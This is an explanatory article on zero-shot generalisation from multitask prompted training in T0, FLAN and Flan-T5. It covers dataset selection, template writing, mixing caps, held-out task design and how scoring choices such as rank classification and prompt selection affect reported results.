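# Zero-shot generalisation from multitask instruction tuning: T0, Flan-T5 and the effect of model size

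## What is zero-shot generalisation, and why train on many tasks at once?

Zero-shot generalisation is a language model's ability to perform a kind of task it was not trained on, given only a description of the task in words. Multitask instruction tuning is one way to produce it. Researchers take a model already trained on a large body of text, train it further on many existing language datasets rewritten as plain-language prompts, and then test it on kinds of task they kept out of that further training. The best-known openly released models of this type are T0, which the BigScience research collaboration released in October 2021, and Flan-T5, which Google released a year later. Both are small and old by the standards of late 2026, but their weights and training data are public, so other researchers have learned a good deal about where the ability comes from and how far it extends.

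### Pretraining, finetuning and prompts

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The largest T0 and Flan-T5 models have 11 billion parameters. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that was T0's main comparison, has 175 billion.

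Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to fill in or continue ordinary text, mostly from the web. This needs no labels because the text itself supplies the right answers. In finetuning, the model is trained further on labelled examples, each an input with its correct output. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, that finetuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task. They also worried that a model finetuned on one narrow dataset learns patterns peculiar to that dataset, so its score overstates how well it can do the task.

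Their alternative leaves the model's parameters unchanged and puts the task into the prompt, the text the model receives before answering. A few-shot prompt contains some solved examples before the new case (typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3), while a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. Brown and colleagues thought the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, since even a person asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash may not know what the table should contain. The terms are still in use, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes them in the same way.

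In a zero-shot test of an instruction-tuned model, the prompt contains no solved examples. If the researchers have set the test up properly, the tuning data also contains no examples of that kind of task. T0 had still trained on millions of solved examples before it was tested.

### Datasets, tasks and templates

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity" follows from "I hate pigeons". This pair comes from an NLI dataset called MNLI.

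A dataset is a collection of such records. Each MNLI record has a premise (the first sentence), a hypothesis (the second) and a label, which here is "entailment". *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), which introduced T0, uses "task" to mean a general ability that a group of datasets tests, so MNLI is one of several datasets for the NLI task.

A prompt template is a text pattern with slots that turns a record into something a model can read and answer. One of the T0 templates for NLI asks whether, if the premise is true, the hypothesis is also true, and it translates the three labels into "yes", "maybe" and "no". Applied to the pigeon record, it gives an English question whose correct answer is "yes". Another template could word the same record quite differently. For a model trained on one NLI dataset, a new template for that dataset is a small change,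 a different NLI dataset is a larger one, and a new task is the largest of the three.

### T5 and T5+LM

T0 and Flan-T5 both descend from Google's T5. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) cast every problem as text in and text out, so that even in classification the model writes its answer as a word. Their version of the pigeon item opened with the tag "mnli premise:" and the model had to output "entailment". The tag identified the dataset to the model only because finetuning had tied the two together. T5 came in sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, according to *mT5* (2020), the paper on its multilingual successor. T5 was pretrained on C4, about 750 gigabytes of cleaned English web pages.

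The architecture is an encoder-decoder. The encoder is a stack of layers that processes the whole input, and each position can draw on every other position. The decoder is a second stack that produces the output one token at a time, drawing on the encoder's result and the output so far. A decoder-only model such as GPT-3 has a single stack that processes input and output as one continuous string, and each position can draw only on what comes before it. In the pigeon example, a decoder-only model therefore has to represent the premise without the hypothesis, whereas an encoder can process the two sentences together.

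This also makes it harder to compare models by size. Raffel and colleagues worked out that an encoder-decoder model takes roughly as much computation per example as a decoder-only model with half its parameters, because the input passes through one stack and the output through the other. An 11-billion-parameter T5 therefore takes roughly as much computation to run as a decoder-only model with 5.5 billion parameters.

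During pretraining, T5 learned to restore missing spans of text. The procedure drops 15% of the tokens at random and puts a distinct marker in each gap. For example, it might remove "for inviting" and "last" from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", and the model must then output those pieces, each preceded by its marker. Raffel and colleagues compared this with ordinary next-word prediction by finetuning and testing models pretrained each way. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the same encoder-decoder architecture averaged 71.4 with masked spans and 64.3 with next-word prediction.

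In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) pointed out that the exercise has a drawback for prompting. During pretraining, T5 never received a natural passage free of markers, and every output began with a marker. Finetuning overcomes this easily, but they suspected that a prompt alone would not. In their experiments, they froze the model and trained only a short string of numerical vectors placed before the input. On many tasks, the mid-sized T5 models never learned to give a permitted answer and scored zero, mostly because they copied parts of the input or returned an empty string.

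Their remedy was to pretrain the model further, this time on plain continuation, in which the model receives the start of a passage and must produce the rest. The longest run took 100,000 steps, a tenth of the original pretraining. Webson and colleagues report the same run as 100 billion tokens, compared with one trillion in T5's original pretraining. The result is T5+LM, the starting point for both T0 and Flan-T5.

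The pretrained model behind T0 and Flan-T5 performed poorly zero-shot. When Lester and colleagues tried GPT-3's hand-written prompts on it, it scored far below GPT-3 models of comparable size. For T0 and Flan-T5, the gain from instruction tuning, meaning the tuned model's score minus the untuned model's score, is therefore measured from a low base.

### The hypothesis of implicit multitask learning

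The idea behind T0 goes back to GPT-2, a decoder-only model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could still answer some questions, translate a little and summarise crudely. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), attributes this to the variety of the web text, which contains "naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks".

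*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes learning a single task as estimating the probability of an output given an input, *p*(output | input). A general system has to do different things with the same input, so it must estimate *p*(output | input, task). The task, input and output can all be written as text. For example, a text might contain an instruction to translate into French, an English sentence and its French version, and a model that predicts the French version well has translated the sentence. Similar examples occur naturally in the GPT-2 training data, which included a news item that quotes a Canadian politician's post in French and then gives what it "translates as". Radford and colleagues speculated that a model with enough capacity would learn to infer and perform the tasks in its text because that helps it predict the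 text.

GPT-3 scaled the same approach to 175 billion parameters. Zero-shot performance rose steadily with size and few-shot performance rose faster, though performance on NLI remained weak. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether such a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training.

Webson and colleagues questioned how implicit this learning is. Many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, and such a page is ordinary supervised training data for question answering, regardless of why it was collected. They suspected that such material accounts for much of the zero-shot ability of large models. If so, a much smaller model might acquire the same ability if it were trained directly on tasks collected for that purpose and phrased as prompts. It might also depend less on the exact wording of the prompt, to which GPT-3 was sensitive.

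Radford and colleagues considered explicit multitask training but decided against it because there were too few datasets. Their small preliminary experiments favoured explicit supervision, since learning from raw text was much slower. But if each dataset with its objective counts as one example of a task, a model may need hundreds or thousands of them, and the two most ambitious efforts up to 2019 had used 10 and 17. T0 tested whether a few dozen datasets, each with several templates, would be enough for a pretrained model. Success would show that explicit training can produce zero-shot ability, but not whether GPT-3 had acquired its own ability in the way the hypothesis describes.

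### From UnifiedQA to Flan-T5

Several groups were moving in this direction at about the same time.

*UnifiedQA* (Khashabi, Min and colleagues, May 2020) trained a single question-answering model on eight datasets in four formats. The model also performed well on 12 further datasets, all in formats it already knew. *CrossFit* (Ye, Lin and Ren, April 2021) went beyond question answering and divided 160 tasks into seen and unseen, but it finetuned the model on a few examples of each unseen task, 16 per class for classification. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, April 2021) introduced Natural Instructions, which reused the directions that dataset builders had written for their paid annotators, and tested whether a model could carry out an unseen task from such directions.

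FLAN followed in September 2021. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained a decoder-only Google model of 137 billion parameters on 62 datasets and called the method instruction tuning. T0 appeared in October and used largely the same method, which Webson and colleagues call multitask prompted training, in a model less than a tenth of the size. In April 2022, *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) expanded the earlier collection from 61 tasks to 1,616, with the help of 88 contributors. Flan-T5 followed in October 2022, trained on a merger of most of these resources. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) count 1,836 tasks in that merger.

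Those totals are hard to compare because, as Ye and colleagues note, the word "task" is overloaded. Mishra and colleagues divided nine datasets into 61 tasks by treating each step of the annotators' work as a separate task, while Webson and colleagues grouped 62 datasets into 12 tasks. The growth from dozens of tasks to well over a thousand is real, but part of it comes from dividing the data more finely.

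### The test sets

Ten test sets recur in the results for these models. The chance level is the score to expect from guessing among the allowed answers.

| Test set | What the model has to decide | Allowed answers | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 2 | 50% |
| CB | Whether a short text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither | 3 | 33% |
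| ANLI | The same three-way choice, on items that people wrote to defeat existing models | 3 | 33% |
| COPA | Which of two sentences gives the cause or effect of a third | 2 | 50% |
| StoryCloze | Which of two endings fits a four-sentence story | 2 | 50% |
| HellaSwag | Which ending best continues a description of an everyday scene | 4 | 25% |
| Winogrande | Which of two names or nouns belongs in a gap | 2 | 50% |
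| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 2 | 50% |
| MMLU | The answer to an exam question, across 57 subjects | 4 | 25% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) | Varies: 23 tasks on which PaLM, a Google model of 2022, scored below human raters | Varies | Varies by task |

The first three datasets test natural language inference (NLI). COPA, StoryCloze and HellaSwag test sentence completion, and WiC tests word sense disambiguation. Winogrande tests coreference, or working out what a word refers to. Raffel and colleagues illustrate it with the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers know at once that "they" means the councilmen, although the grammar would also allow it to mean the demonstrators. T0's training left out all four kinds of task. The held-out tests for Flan-T5 are MMLU and BBH.

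Chance levels matter because many early zero-shot scores are close to them. Webson and colleagues ran GPT-3 on RTE with ten differently worded prompts, and nine of them gave a median accuracy of about 53%, where guessing would give 50%. Small validation sets also make scores less reliable. CB's has only 56 items, so a single answer changes the accuracy by almost two points. When Raffel and colleagues trained the same baseline model ten times, its CB F1 score, which balances missed answers against false ones, had a standard deviation of 3.2 points. A lead of two or three points on CB is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

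## How are the models trained on prompted tasks?

Researchers trained T0, FLAN and Flan-T5 with ordinary supervised finetuning, but the data was unusual because each training set combined dozens of tasks, or well over a thousand for Flan-T5. Most of the work is building that set. Researchers choose the datasets, write templates, apply them to the records and decide how often to draw from each dataset.

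### Choosing the datasets

Sanh, Webson and colleagues, who created T0, started with datasets used in earlier multitask papers. They removed datasets that were not in English, including those in programming languages, and those that required specialist knowledge, such as biomedicine. They also excluded sources with potentially harmful content, including a dataset of Twitter posts and one from a white supremacist forum. This left 62 datasets across 12 tasks, for training and testing combined.

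T0 was trained on 39 of the 62 datasets. Of these, 21 are for question answering, where the model picks an answer from a list, copies it from a passage, or answers without a passage. Sentiment analysis and summarisation contribute five each. Topic classification and paraphrase identification (deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing) contribute three each, and the last two datasets involve writing text from structured data. The training set is therefore less varied than a count of 39 might suggest. The team could also change a dataset's format. For example, HotpotQA's supporting passages were too long for the model's input, so the team dropped them and kept the questions, which T0 then had to answer from what it had learned in pretraining.

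Two variants, T0+ and T0++, differ from T0 only in being trained on more datasets. T0+ adds ten datasets on which Brown and colleagues had tested GPT-3, including HellaSwag and TriviaQA. Sanh and colleagues had kept these out of T0's training data to make its comparison with GPT-3 fair. T0++ adds six more from SuperGLUE, including COPA and WiC but not the two NLI datasets, RTE and CB, which brings the total to 55. A HellaSwag score is therefore a zero-shot result for T0 but not for T0+ or T0++. The team also trained a smaller version of T0 with 3 billion parameters.

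For FLAN, Wei and colleagues collected 62 public datasets and sorted them into 12 groups, or clusters. T0's totals are the same by coincidence, and the collections differ. FLAN's includes translation, for example, which T0's English-only rule excluded. Wei and colleagues trained a separate model for each cluster they wanted to test and left that cluster out of that model's training data, so FLAN has no single training set.

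### Writing the templates

The T0 team built its own tool for writing templates. In *PromptSource*, Bach, Sanh and colleagues (2022) describe a prompt as a function that takes a record from a dataset and returns an input text and a target text. Writing a prompt is closer to programming than to labelling data, because one wording mistake affects every record in the dataset.

The team chose Jinja, a templating language designed for web pages, for writing these functions. Python code would have allowed anything, but other researchers would have struggled to analyse or modify the results. A fixed set of rules would have been easy to analyse, but the team could not list enough rules to cover all the formats in its datasets. A Jinja template is mostly ordinary text, with the names of the dataset's fields in double curly brackets and three vertical bars between the input and the target. A template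 can also skip records it does not suit, pick one of several valid answers at random, and store the list of permitted answers, which researchers later use to score the model.

A contributor browses the dataset, drafts a template and immediately sees it applied to real examples. They also note details such as whether the template expresses the dataset's original task, and write several more versions. Other contributors review each template before it enters the shared collection. According to Sanh and colleagues, 36 people from 24 institutions in eight countries took part.

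The guidelines gave contributors a lot of freedom, but both input and target had to be natural language, and an adult without specialist knowledge had to be able to tell what the task was. The target could contain only the answer, so a phrase such as "The answer is" had to go into the input. The team removed prompts that required counting or numerical positions. In reading comprehension, for example, the model copies out the answer instead of giving its location in the passage. Bach and colleagues also noticed in early experiments that prompts tended to work worse without a list of the permitted answers, and they encouraged contributors to include one in some of their templates. For variety, they wanted five to ten or more differently worded prompts for each dataset.

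The shared collection, the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets when Sanh and colleagues described it, an average of 11.7 per dataset. T0 was trained on only 39 of these datasets, with an average of 8.03 templates each, or about 313 in total. Roughly 90 of those templates did not correspond to the dataset's original task.

Wei and colleagues wrote FLAN's templates themselves, ten for each dataset. Up to three of the ten "turned the task around", for example by asking for a film review with a given sentiment instead of the sentiment of a given review. For classification tasks, they added a suffix that listed the permitted answers. Sanh and colleagues considered their own templates more diverse in length and style, and cited one in which the user is a website administrator with a practical problem.

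### One record, three training pairs

That template belongs to the Quora Question Pairs dataset, which T0 used for paraphrase identification. Each record has two questions from Quora and a label for whether they mean the same thing. In one record the questions are "How is air traffic controlled?" and "How do you become an air traffic controller?", and the label marks them as different. The table shows three training pairs made from this record. The first two are close to real T0 templates, and the third is an illustration of input inversion, which makes a new task by swapping input and output.

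| Template | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | First question: How is air traffic controlled? Second question: How do you become an air traffic controller? Are these duplicates or not duplicates? | Not duplicates |
| Website administrator | I run the website Quora. One post asks "How is air traffic controlled?" and another asks "How do you become an air traffic controller?" I can merge posts that ask the same thing. Can I merge these? | No |
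| Input inversion | Write a question that resembles "How is air traffic controlled?" but asks something different. | How do you become an air traffic controller? |

The first two pairs require the same judgement, but their correct outputs differ because the prompts permit different answers. In the inverted pair, the input contains the label and one of the questions, and the target is the other question, so the model has to write a question instead of choosing a label. Many other questions would satisfy that instruction equally well, but only the one in the record counts as correct in training.

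Inversion is more natural in question answering. Bach and colleagues give the example of a dataset with one prompt where the model answers a question about a passage, and another where it is given the passage and the answer and writes the question. Sanh and colleagues trained T0 on templates of this kind for diversity but left them out of its test scores, because the results would not be comparable with published results on the original tasks.

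The T0 team formatted each example with many of its dataset's templates, so the same example could appear in training under several wordings, while Wei and colleagues picked one of the ten templates at random for each FLAN example.

### Mixing datasets of different sizes

The number of examples per dataset in T0's training data varies by two orders of magnitude. If all the examples were pooled, the model would spend most of its training on the few largest datasets. Giving every dataset equal weight would instead make the model repeat the smallest ones many times, and it might memorise them.

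A common compromise, which FLAN took from Raffel and colleagues, is examples-proportional mixing with a cap. Each dataset's weight is proportional to its number of examples, but examples beyond a limit *K* do not count. If dataset *m* has *e*ₘ examples, the probability of drawing the next training example from it is

*r*ₘ = min(*e*ₘ, *K*) / Σₙ min(*e*ₙ, *K*)

where the sum runs over all the datasets. Suppose there are three datasets, with 2,000, 10,000 and 400,000 examples, and the cap is 3,000. The capped sizes are 2,000, 3,000 and 3,000, which add up to 8,000.

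| Examples in the dataset | Share without a cap | Counted as | Share with a cap of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.5% | 2,000 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 3,000 | 37.5% |
| 400,000 | 97.1% | 3,000 | 37.5% |

The cap affects only the sampling rate and does not delete any data. Over 80,000 draws, the model would go through the smallest dataset ten times and the middle one three times, and it would see at most 7.5% of the largest.

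FLAN used this cap of 3,000, along with a separate limit of 30,000 examples from any one dataset. Every dataset with at least 3,000 examples therefore gets the same weight, and the mixture is close to uniform. Raffel and colleagues had used a far higher cap of 2¹⁹ (524,288) examples in their multitask experiments, which preserves most of the differences in dataset size.

For T0, Sanh and colleagues sampled datasets in proportion to their size, but they counted any dataset with more than 500,000 examples as having 500,000 divided by its number of templates. A dataset of two million examples with ten templates therefore counts as 50,000. The division makes sense if the sampling treats each template's version of the dataset separately, because the ten versions then add up to 500,000. Oddly, a dataset of exactly 500,000 examples keeps its full count, while a slightly larger one with ten templates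 counts as only 50,000.

### Training on the answer tokens

Once the pairs are ready, training follows the standard procedure for text-to-text models. Let *x* be the input, *y* the target with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, and θ the model's parameters. The loss for one pair is the negative log-probability of the target given the input:

*L*(θ) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*; θ) = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁; θ)

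The second form follows because the model produces the target one token at a time, so the probability of the target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. During training, the decoder receives the correct earlier tokens at each position, even where its predictions would have been wrong.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each word in the target "Not duplicates" from the table is one token. If the model gives "Not" a probability of 0.5 and then "duplicates" a probability of 0.8, the whole target has a probability of 0.4 and the loss is 0.92 (using natural logarithms). If training raises the two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.62. It would reach zero only if the model gave both tokens a probability of 1.

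The loss is summed over only the target's tokens. T0 processes the prompt in its encoder but is never trained to produce it, whereas GPT-3 was trained to predict every token of its training text. T0 therefore learns about the instruction only insofar as it helps predict the answer. Long targets also weigh more than short ones, since a 100-token summary contributes 100 terms and a one-token "No" contributes one. As a result, a task's share of the examples can differ considerably from its share of the loss.

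After each batch of pairs, the training program computes how the loss would change with each parameter and moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Both T0 and FLAN used Adafactor, an optimisation method that adjusts the step for individual parameters and needs relatively little memory. T0's training updated all 11 billion parameters of the encoder and decoder, whereas Lester and colleagues had kept the model itself frozen in their prompt experiments.

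Most prompts are much shorter than the model's maximum input, so both teams packed several examples into each sequence to avoid wasting computation. Inputs were limited to 1,024 tokens and targets to 256, and the T0 team cut off anything longer. The T0 team saved checkpoints during training and kept the one that scored highest on validation data from the training datasets. They did not use the held-out tasks for this choice because that would have leaked information into the zero-shot test. Wei and colleagues used the last checkpoint.

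### The Flan 2022 mixture

Flan-T5 has the same training objective and starting point (T5+LM) as T0, but a much broader training set. Longpre and colleagues call this set Flan 2022 and estimate that it contains about 15 million examples. It combines the original FLAN data, the P3 data used to train T0, and Super-NaturalInstructions with new dialogue, program synthesis (writing code from a description) and chain-of-thought data. In chain-of-thought examples, the target sets out intermediate reasoning steps before the final answer, such as the calculation for an arithmetic word problem.

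T0 and the main FLAN models were trained only on zero-shot prompts. Flan 2022 mixes these with few-shot prompts, which contain two, three or five solved examples, and with prompts that request an explanation along with the answer. In the air-traffic case, a few-shot input might begin with three other pairs of questions, each with its correct label. Longpre and colleagues also varied the layout, for instance by putting the instruction before or after the solved examples, changing the separators and sometimes leaving out the list of permitted answers.

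Longpre and colleagues also extended input inversion to the dialogue, program and chain-of-thought data, since the older collections already included some inverted tasks. They added three inverted examples for every ten ordinary ones. In an inverted dialogue example, the model is given the current turn and must generate the conversation that led up to it. In an inverted program example, it is given the code and must generate the problem the code solves. Each chain-of-thought record has a question, an explanation and an answer, and the researchers used every arrangement in which at least one of the three is the output.

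Longpre and colleagues also set a weight for each source as a whole, because the sources differ so much in size and style. They gave 46% of the mixture to the original FLAN data together with the dialogue and program data, 28% to P3 and 25% to Super-NaturalInstructions, which left very little for chain-of-thought examples. To choose the weights, they left out one source at a time and measured the effect on test scores. This narrowed the range of plausible weights, and they chose within it by what they call "practitioner's intuition".

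### The three recipes compared

The table compares the three recipes. The number of steps for T0 comes from the model card that BigScience published with the weights. Longpre and colleagues used the tuning settings from the paper that introduced Flan-T5 but did not restate them, so the table has a dash for those entries.

| | T0 | FLAN | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | T5+LM, an encoder-decoder with 11 billion parameters | LaMDA-PT, a decoder-only model with 137 billion parameters | T5+LM in five sizes, up to 11 billion parameters |
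| Training data | 39 datasets (T0+ 49, T0++ 55) from P3, which has 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets | 62 datasets, minus the cluster under test | 1,836 tasks from the FLAN data, P3, Super-NaturalInstructions, and chain-of-thought, dialogue and program data |
| Templates | About 8 per dataset | 10 per dataset | Those of its sources, with hundreds more added |
| Prompt types | Zero-shot | Zero-shot | Zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought |
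| Balancing | By size; datasets over 500,000 count as 500,000 divided by the number of templates | By size, with a cap of 3,000 | A chosen weight for each source |
| Batch size | 1,024 sequences, about a million input tokens | 8,192 tokens | – |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.00003 | – |
| Steps | 12,200 | 30,000 | – |
| Hardware and time | 512 TPU v3 cores for 27 hours | 128 TPU v3 cores for 60 hours | – |
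| Cost relative to pretraining | About 2.6% of the core-hours | Under 2% of the steps | – |

Tuning takes much less compute than pretraining. Sanh and colleagues report that pretraining the largest T5 took 528 hours on 1,024 TPU cores, or about 541,000 core-hours. T0's final run took about 13,800 core-hours. All of their training runs together, including those used to develop the recipe, took 270 hours, ten times as long as the final run, and covered 250 billion tokens, a quarter of what T5 had processed in pretraining.

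Measured in tokens, T0 received much more instruction tuning than FLAN, even though FLAN trained for more than twice as many steps. FLAN's batches were over a hundred times smaller, so it trained on only about 246 million tokens of prompted text, compared with the 2.49 trillion in its pretraining corpus. T0's run had room for about 12.8 billion input tokens, roughly fifty times FLAN's total, although T0 has less than a tenth as many parameters.

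## What counts as an unseen task, and how are answers scored?

A zero-shot score depends on which tasks the researchers left out of training, and these differed between FLAN, T0 and Flan-T5. For example, RTE is an unseen task for T0, but Flan-T5 was trained on RTE's training examples. The researchers also used different methods to turn a model's output into a score, and on a small test set the choice of method can change the score by 20 points.

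### Three held-out designs

Wei and colleagues count a dataset as unseen only if the model has trained on nothing from any cluster the dataset belongs to. They trained a separate FLAN model for each cluster under test, so the published scores come from several models. The model tested on NLI had been trained on translation and commonsense reasoning, while the model tested on translation had been trained on NLI. Where clusters overlap, the team removed more than one from training. For example, when they tested reading comprehension that requires commonsense, they also removed the ordinary reading comprehension and commonsense clusters.

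T0 is a single model whose training data excluded all four of NLI, coreference, sentence completion and word sense disambiguation. Webson and colleagues held out NLI because most people find it intuitive, even though hardly any have practised classifying premises and hypotheses. They held out coreference and word sense disambiguation for the same reason, and sentence completion because it might be too similar to NLI. This gave them 11 test datasets, counting ANLI's three rounds separately, and they added 14 tasks from BIG-bench, the large community collection that BBH was later drawn from.

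T0+ and T0++ trained on more datasets than T0, so they have fewer unseen tasks. T0++ trained on WSC, an older coreference dataset, so Winogrande is a new dataset for T0++ but not a new task. Only NLI and the BIG-bench tasks remain fully held out.

For Flan-T5, Longpre and colleagues report held-in and held-out results separately. The held-in score is an average over eight validation sets: RTE, the three rounds of ANLI, and four sets of questions, three of them from school science exams. The validation items are new to the model, but the training mixture contained other items from the same datasets. The held-out tests are MMLU and BBH. Super-NaturalInstructions included some MMLU tasks, which the team removed before training.

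| | FLAN | T0 | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained | One for each cluster under test | One main model | One for each size |
| Left out of training | The cluster under test and any close relatives | NLI, coreference, sentence completion, word sense disambiguation | MMLU and BBH |
| Status of RTE and ANLI | Held-out | Held-out | Held-in |
| Did the model tested on NLI train on paraphrase data? | No | Yes | Yes, and on NLI |
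| Did it train on sentence completion? | Yes | No | Yes |

"Held-out" means different things in the T0 and Flan-T5 papers, so their scores are not directly comparable. T0's ANLI score measures transfer from other tasks, while Flan-T5's measures ordinary supervised learning on ANLI. Flan-T5's held-out scores come from exam questions and BBH puzzles, which differ from T0's tests in difficulty and often in chance level. Longpre and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by training a separate copy of the same pretrained model on each collection and running the same tests on every copy.

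MMLU is an unseen benchmark for Flan-T5, but the model's training data included many other multiple-choice datasets, such as ARC, a set of school science questions. T0's scheme groups question-answering datasets mainly by format, so MMLU would count as one more multiple-choice dataset, not a held-out task. A rise in Flan-T5's MMLU score could come from better use of knowledge, practice with the format, or both.

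### How rank classification picks an answer

Most of T0's tests have a short list of permitted answers. Instead of letting the model write freely, Webson and colleagues used rank classification, which scores each permitted answer by the probability the model gives it and takes the highest. If *x* is the prompt, *C* the set of permitted answers and *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on the tokens of answer *c*, the prediction is

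*ŷ* = argmax over *c* in *C* of Σₜ log *p*(*c*ₜ | *x*, *c*₁, …, *c*ₜ₋₁; θ)

The sum is the log-probability of the whole answer. It is the training loss with the sign reversed, so the method picks the answer that would have the lowest loss as a training target.

Suppose the prompt is "The lawn turned green again. What was the cause?" and the permitted answers are "Winter came" and "It rained all week". For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token.

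| Answer | Probability of each token | Probability of the answer | Log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter came | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.09 | −2.41 | −1.20 |
| It rained all week | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.0625 | −2.77 | −0.69 |

Rank classification picks "Winter came", which is wrong. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so longer answers are at a disadvantage. Dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, known as length normalisation, would reverse the choice here. The T0 team left it out for simplicity. The omission hardly matters when the answers are "yes" and "no", but it can matter for COPA or HellaSwag, where the options are phrases or sentences.

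The two probabilities in the example add up to only about 0.15. The rest belongs to other strings, and a model writing freely might well produce one of them. Rank classification ignores those strings, so a model cannot fail the way the mid-sized T5 models of Lester and colleagues often did, by giving no permitted answer. This makes chance level a sensible floor. It also means that T0's gain over T5+LM on these tests cannot come merely from learning to give a permitted answer, though it could still come partly from learning when "yes" should outrank "no" in prompts of this kind.

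Wei and colleagues pointed out that rank classification can also fail when a model spreads its probability over several ways of expressing the same answer. For example, a model might give 0.20 to "yes", 0.15 to "definitely", 0.15 to "that's right" and 0.25 to "no". The affirmative answers total 0.50, but rank classification compares only "yes" with "no" and returns "no". Wei and colleagues therefore ended each classification prompt with the word OPTIONS and a list of the permitted answers. Training on prompts of this form encourages the model to put its probability on the listed wording. The suffix also specifies what kind of answer is expected, which some of T0's prompts do not.

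The studies also prompted their untuned baselines differently. T5+LM answered the same prompts as T0, so only the tuning differed. Wei and colleagues gave LaMDA-PT, FLAN's base model, the prompts that OpenAI had written for GPT-3, because they considered it unsuited to natural instructions without tuning. Their reported gain therefore combines the effect of tuning with that of a change in prompt.

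### The median prompt and the best prompt

Each test dataset has several templates, and the same model can score very differently on them. Webson and colleagues report the median score across all of a dataset's templates and the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the scores. Wei and colleagues report the mean across their templates and the test score of the template that did best on development data, a separate set of labelled examples.

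A median or mean score estimates what a user would get from a reasonable prompt written without any feedback, while the best template's score shows what a user could get after trying up to ten prompts on labelled examples of the task. Webson and colleagues, following earlier work by Perez and others, do not regard the latter as "true" zero-shot testing, because choosing the prompt uses information from labelled examples. They therefore did no prompt selection.

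FLAN's score on CB depends heavily on the prompt template. Its mean over ten templates is 64.1, with a standard deviation of 14.7 points, while the template that did best on the development set scores 83.9. On CB's 56 validation items, those scores correspond to about 36 and 47 correct answers. The claim that FLAN beats zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets uses the best templates.

Whether T0 or FLAN comes out ahead can depend on which scores are compared. On CB, T0's median is 78.6, which is 14.5 points above FLAN's mean. But T0's own mean is only 70.1, because a few prompts do badly, so its lead is 6 points when means are compared. T0's median is 5 points below the score from FLAN's best template. The two teams also wrote different prompts, so none of these three comparisons isolates the difference between the models.

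Choosing a prompt on the same items used for the final score would be worse, because it would inflate that score. If ten prompts all had a true accuracy of 70%, each one's measured score on 56 items would vary by about 6 points by chance. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten would average about 79%. In practice the inflation would be smaller because the prompts share the same items. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the prompt on one set and testing it on another, although they still needed labelled examples to choose it.

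GPT-3's published zero-shot results used one prompt per dataset. Brown and colleagues reported 63.5% on RTE. When Webson and colleagues ran the same wording through OpenAI's public interface, they got 58.8%, still well above the scores from the other nine prompts they tried. They suspect that the published prompt was the best one found by manual tuning on validation data. If so, comparing T0's median score with GPT-3's best understates T0. The gap between 63.5% and 58.8% may also mean that the two models differed, since OpenAI had not disclosed which model the interface served.

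### Is paraphrase detection too close to NLI?

Holding out a task tests transfer only if no very similar task remains in the training data. The main disagreement is over whether paraphrase identification is too similar to natural language inference (NLI). Wei and colleagues excluded each task from training when they tested the other. Webson and colleagues kept three paraphrase datasets in T0's training data and gave two reasons for doing so.

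They first argue that NLI concerns inference in one direction, while a paraphrase requires inference in both. "She bought a red bicycle" entails "She bought a bicycle", but the two are not paraphrases. One member of the team read through ANLI and RTE and found almost no entailment pairs that were also paraphrases. A perfect paraphrase detector would therefore answer "no" to nearly every RTE item and score about 50%, no better than guessing. This is strong evidence against the simplest worry, that a model could solve NLI just by detecting paraphrases. Training on one task may still make a model better at the other, because both involve comparing the meanings of two sentences and usually answering "yes" or "no".

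For their second argument, they cite an earlier experiment in which training on Quora Question Pairs before RTE gave worse results than training on RTE alone. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model in that experiment could still learn the task from RTE's own examples. T0 had no NLI examples at all, so practice with a related task could help it more. A direct test would be to retrain T0 without its paraphrase data and compare the NLI scores, but in its ablations the team varied the number of prompts and datasets instead.

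FLAN is more lenient than T0 on another neighbouring task, sentence completion. The FLAN model tested on NLI was trained on the commonsense cluster, which includes COPA and HellaSwag, whereas T0's training left out sentence completion because the T0 paper considers it too close to NLI. The paper notes that SWAG, a completion dataset, was designed as "commonsense inference" to supplement NLI, and that most NLI datasets do not separate strict deduction from what a reader would naturally assume.

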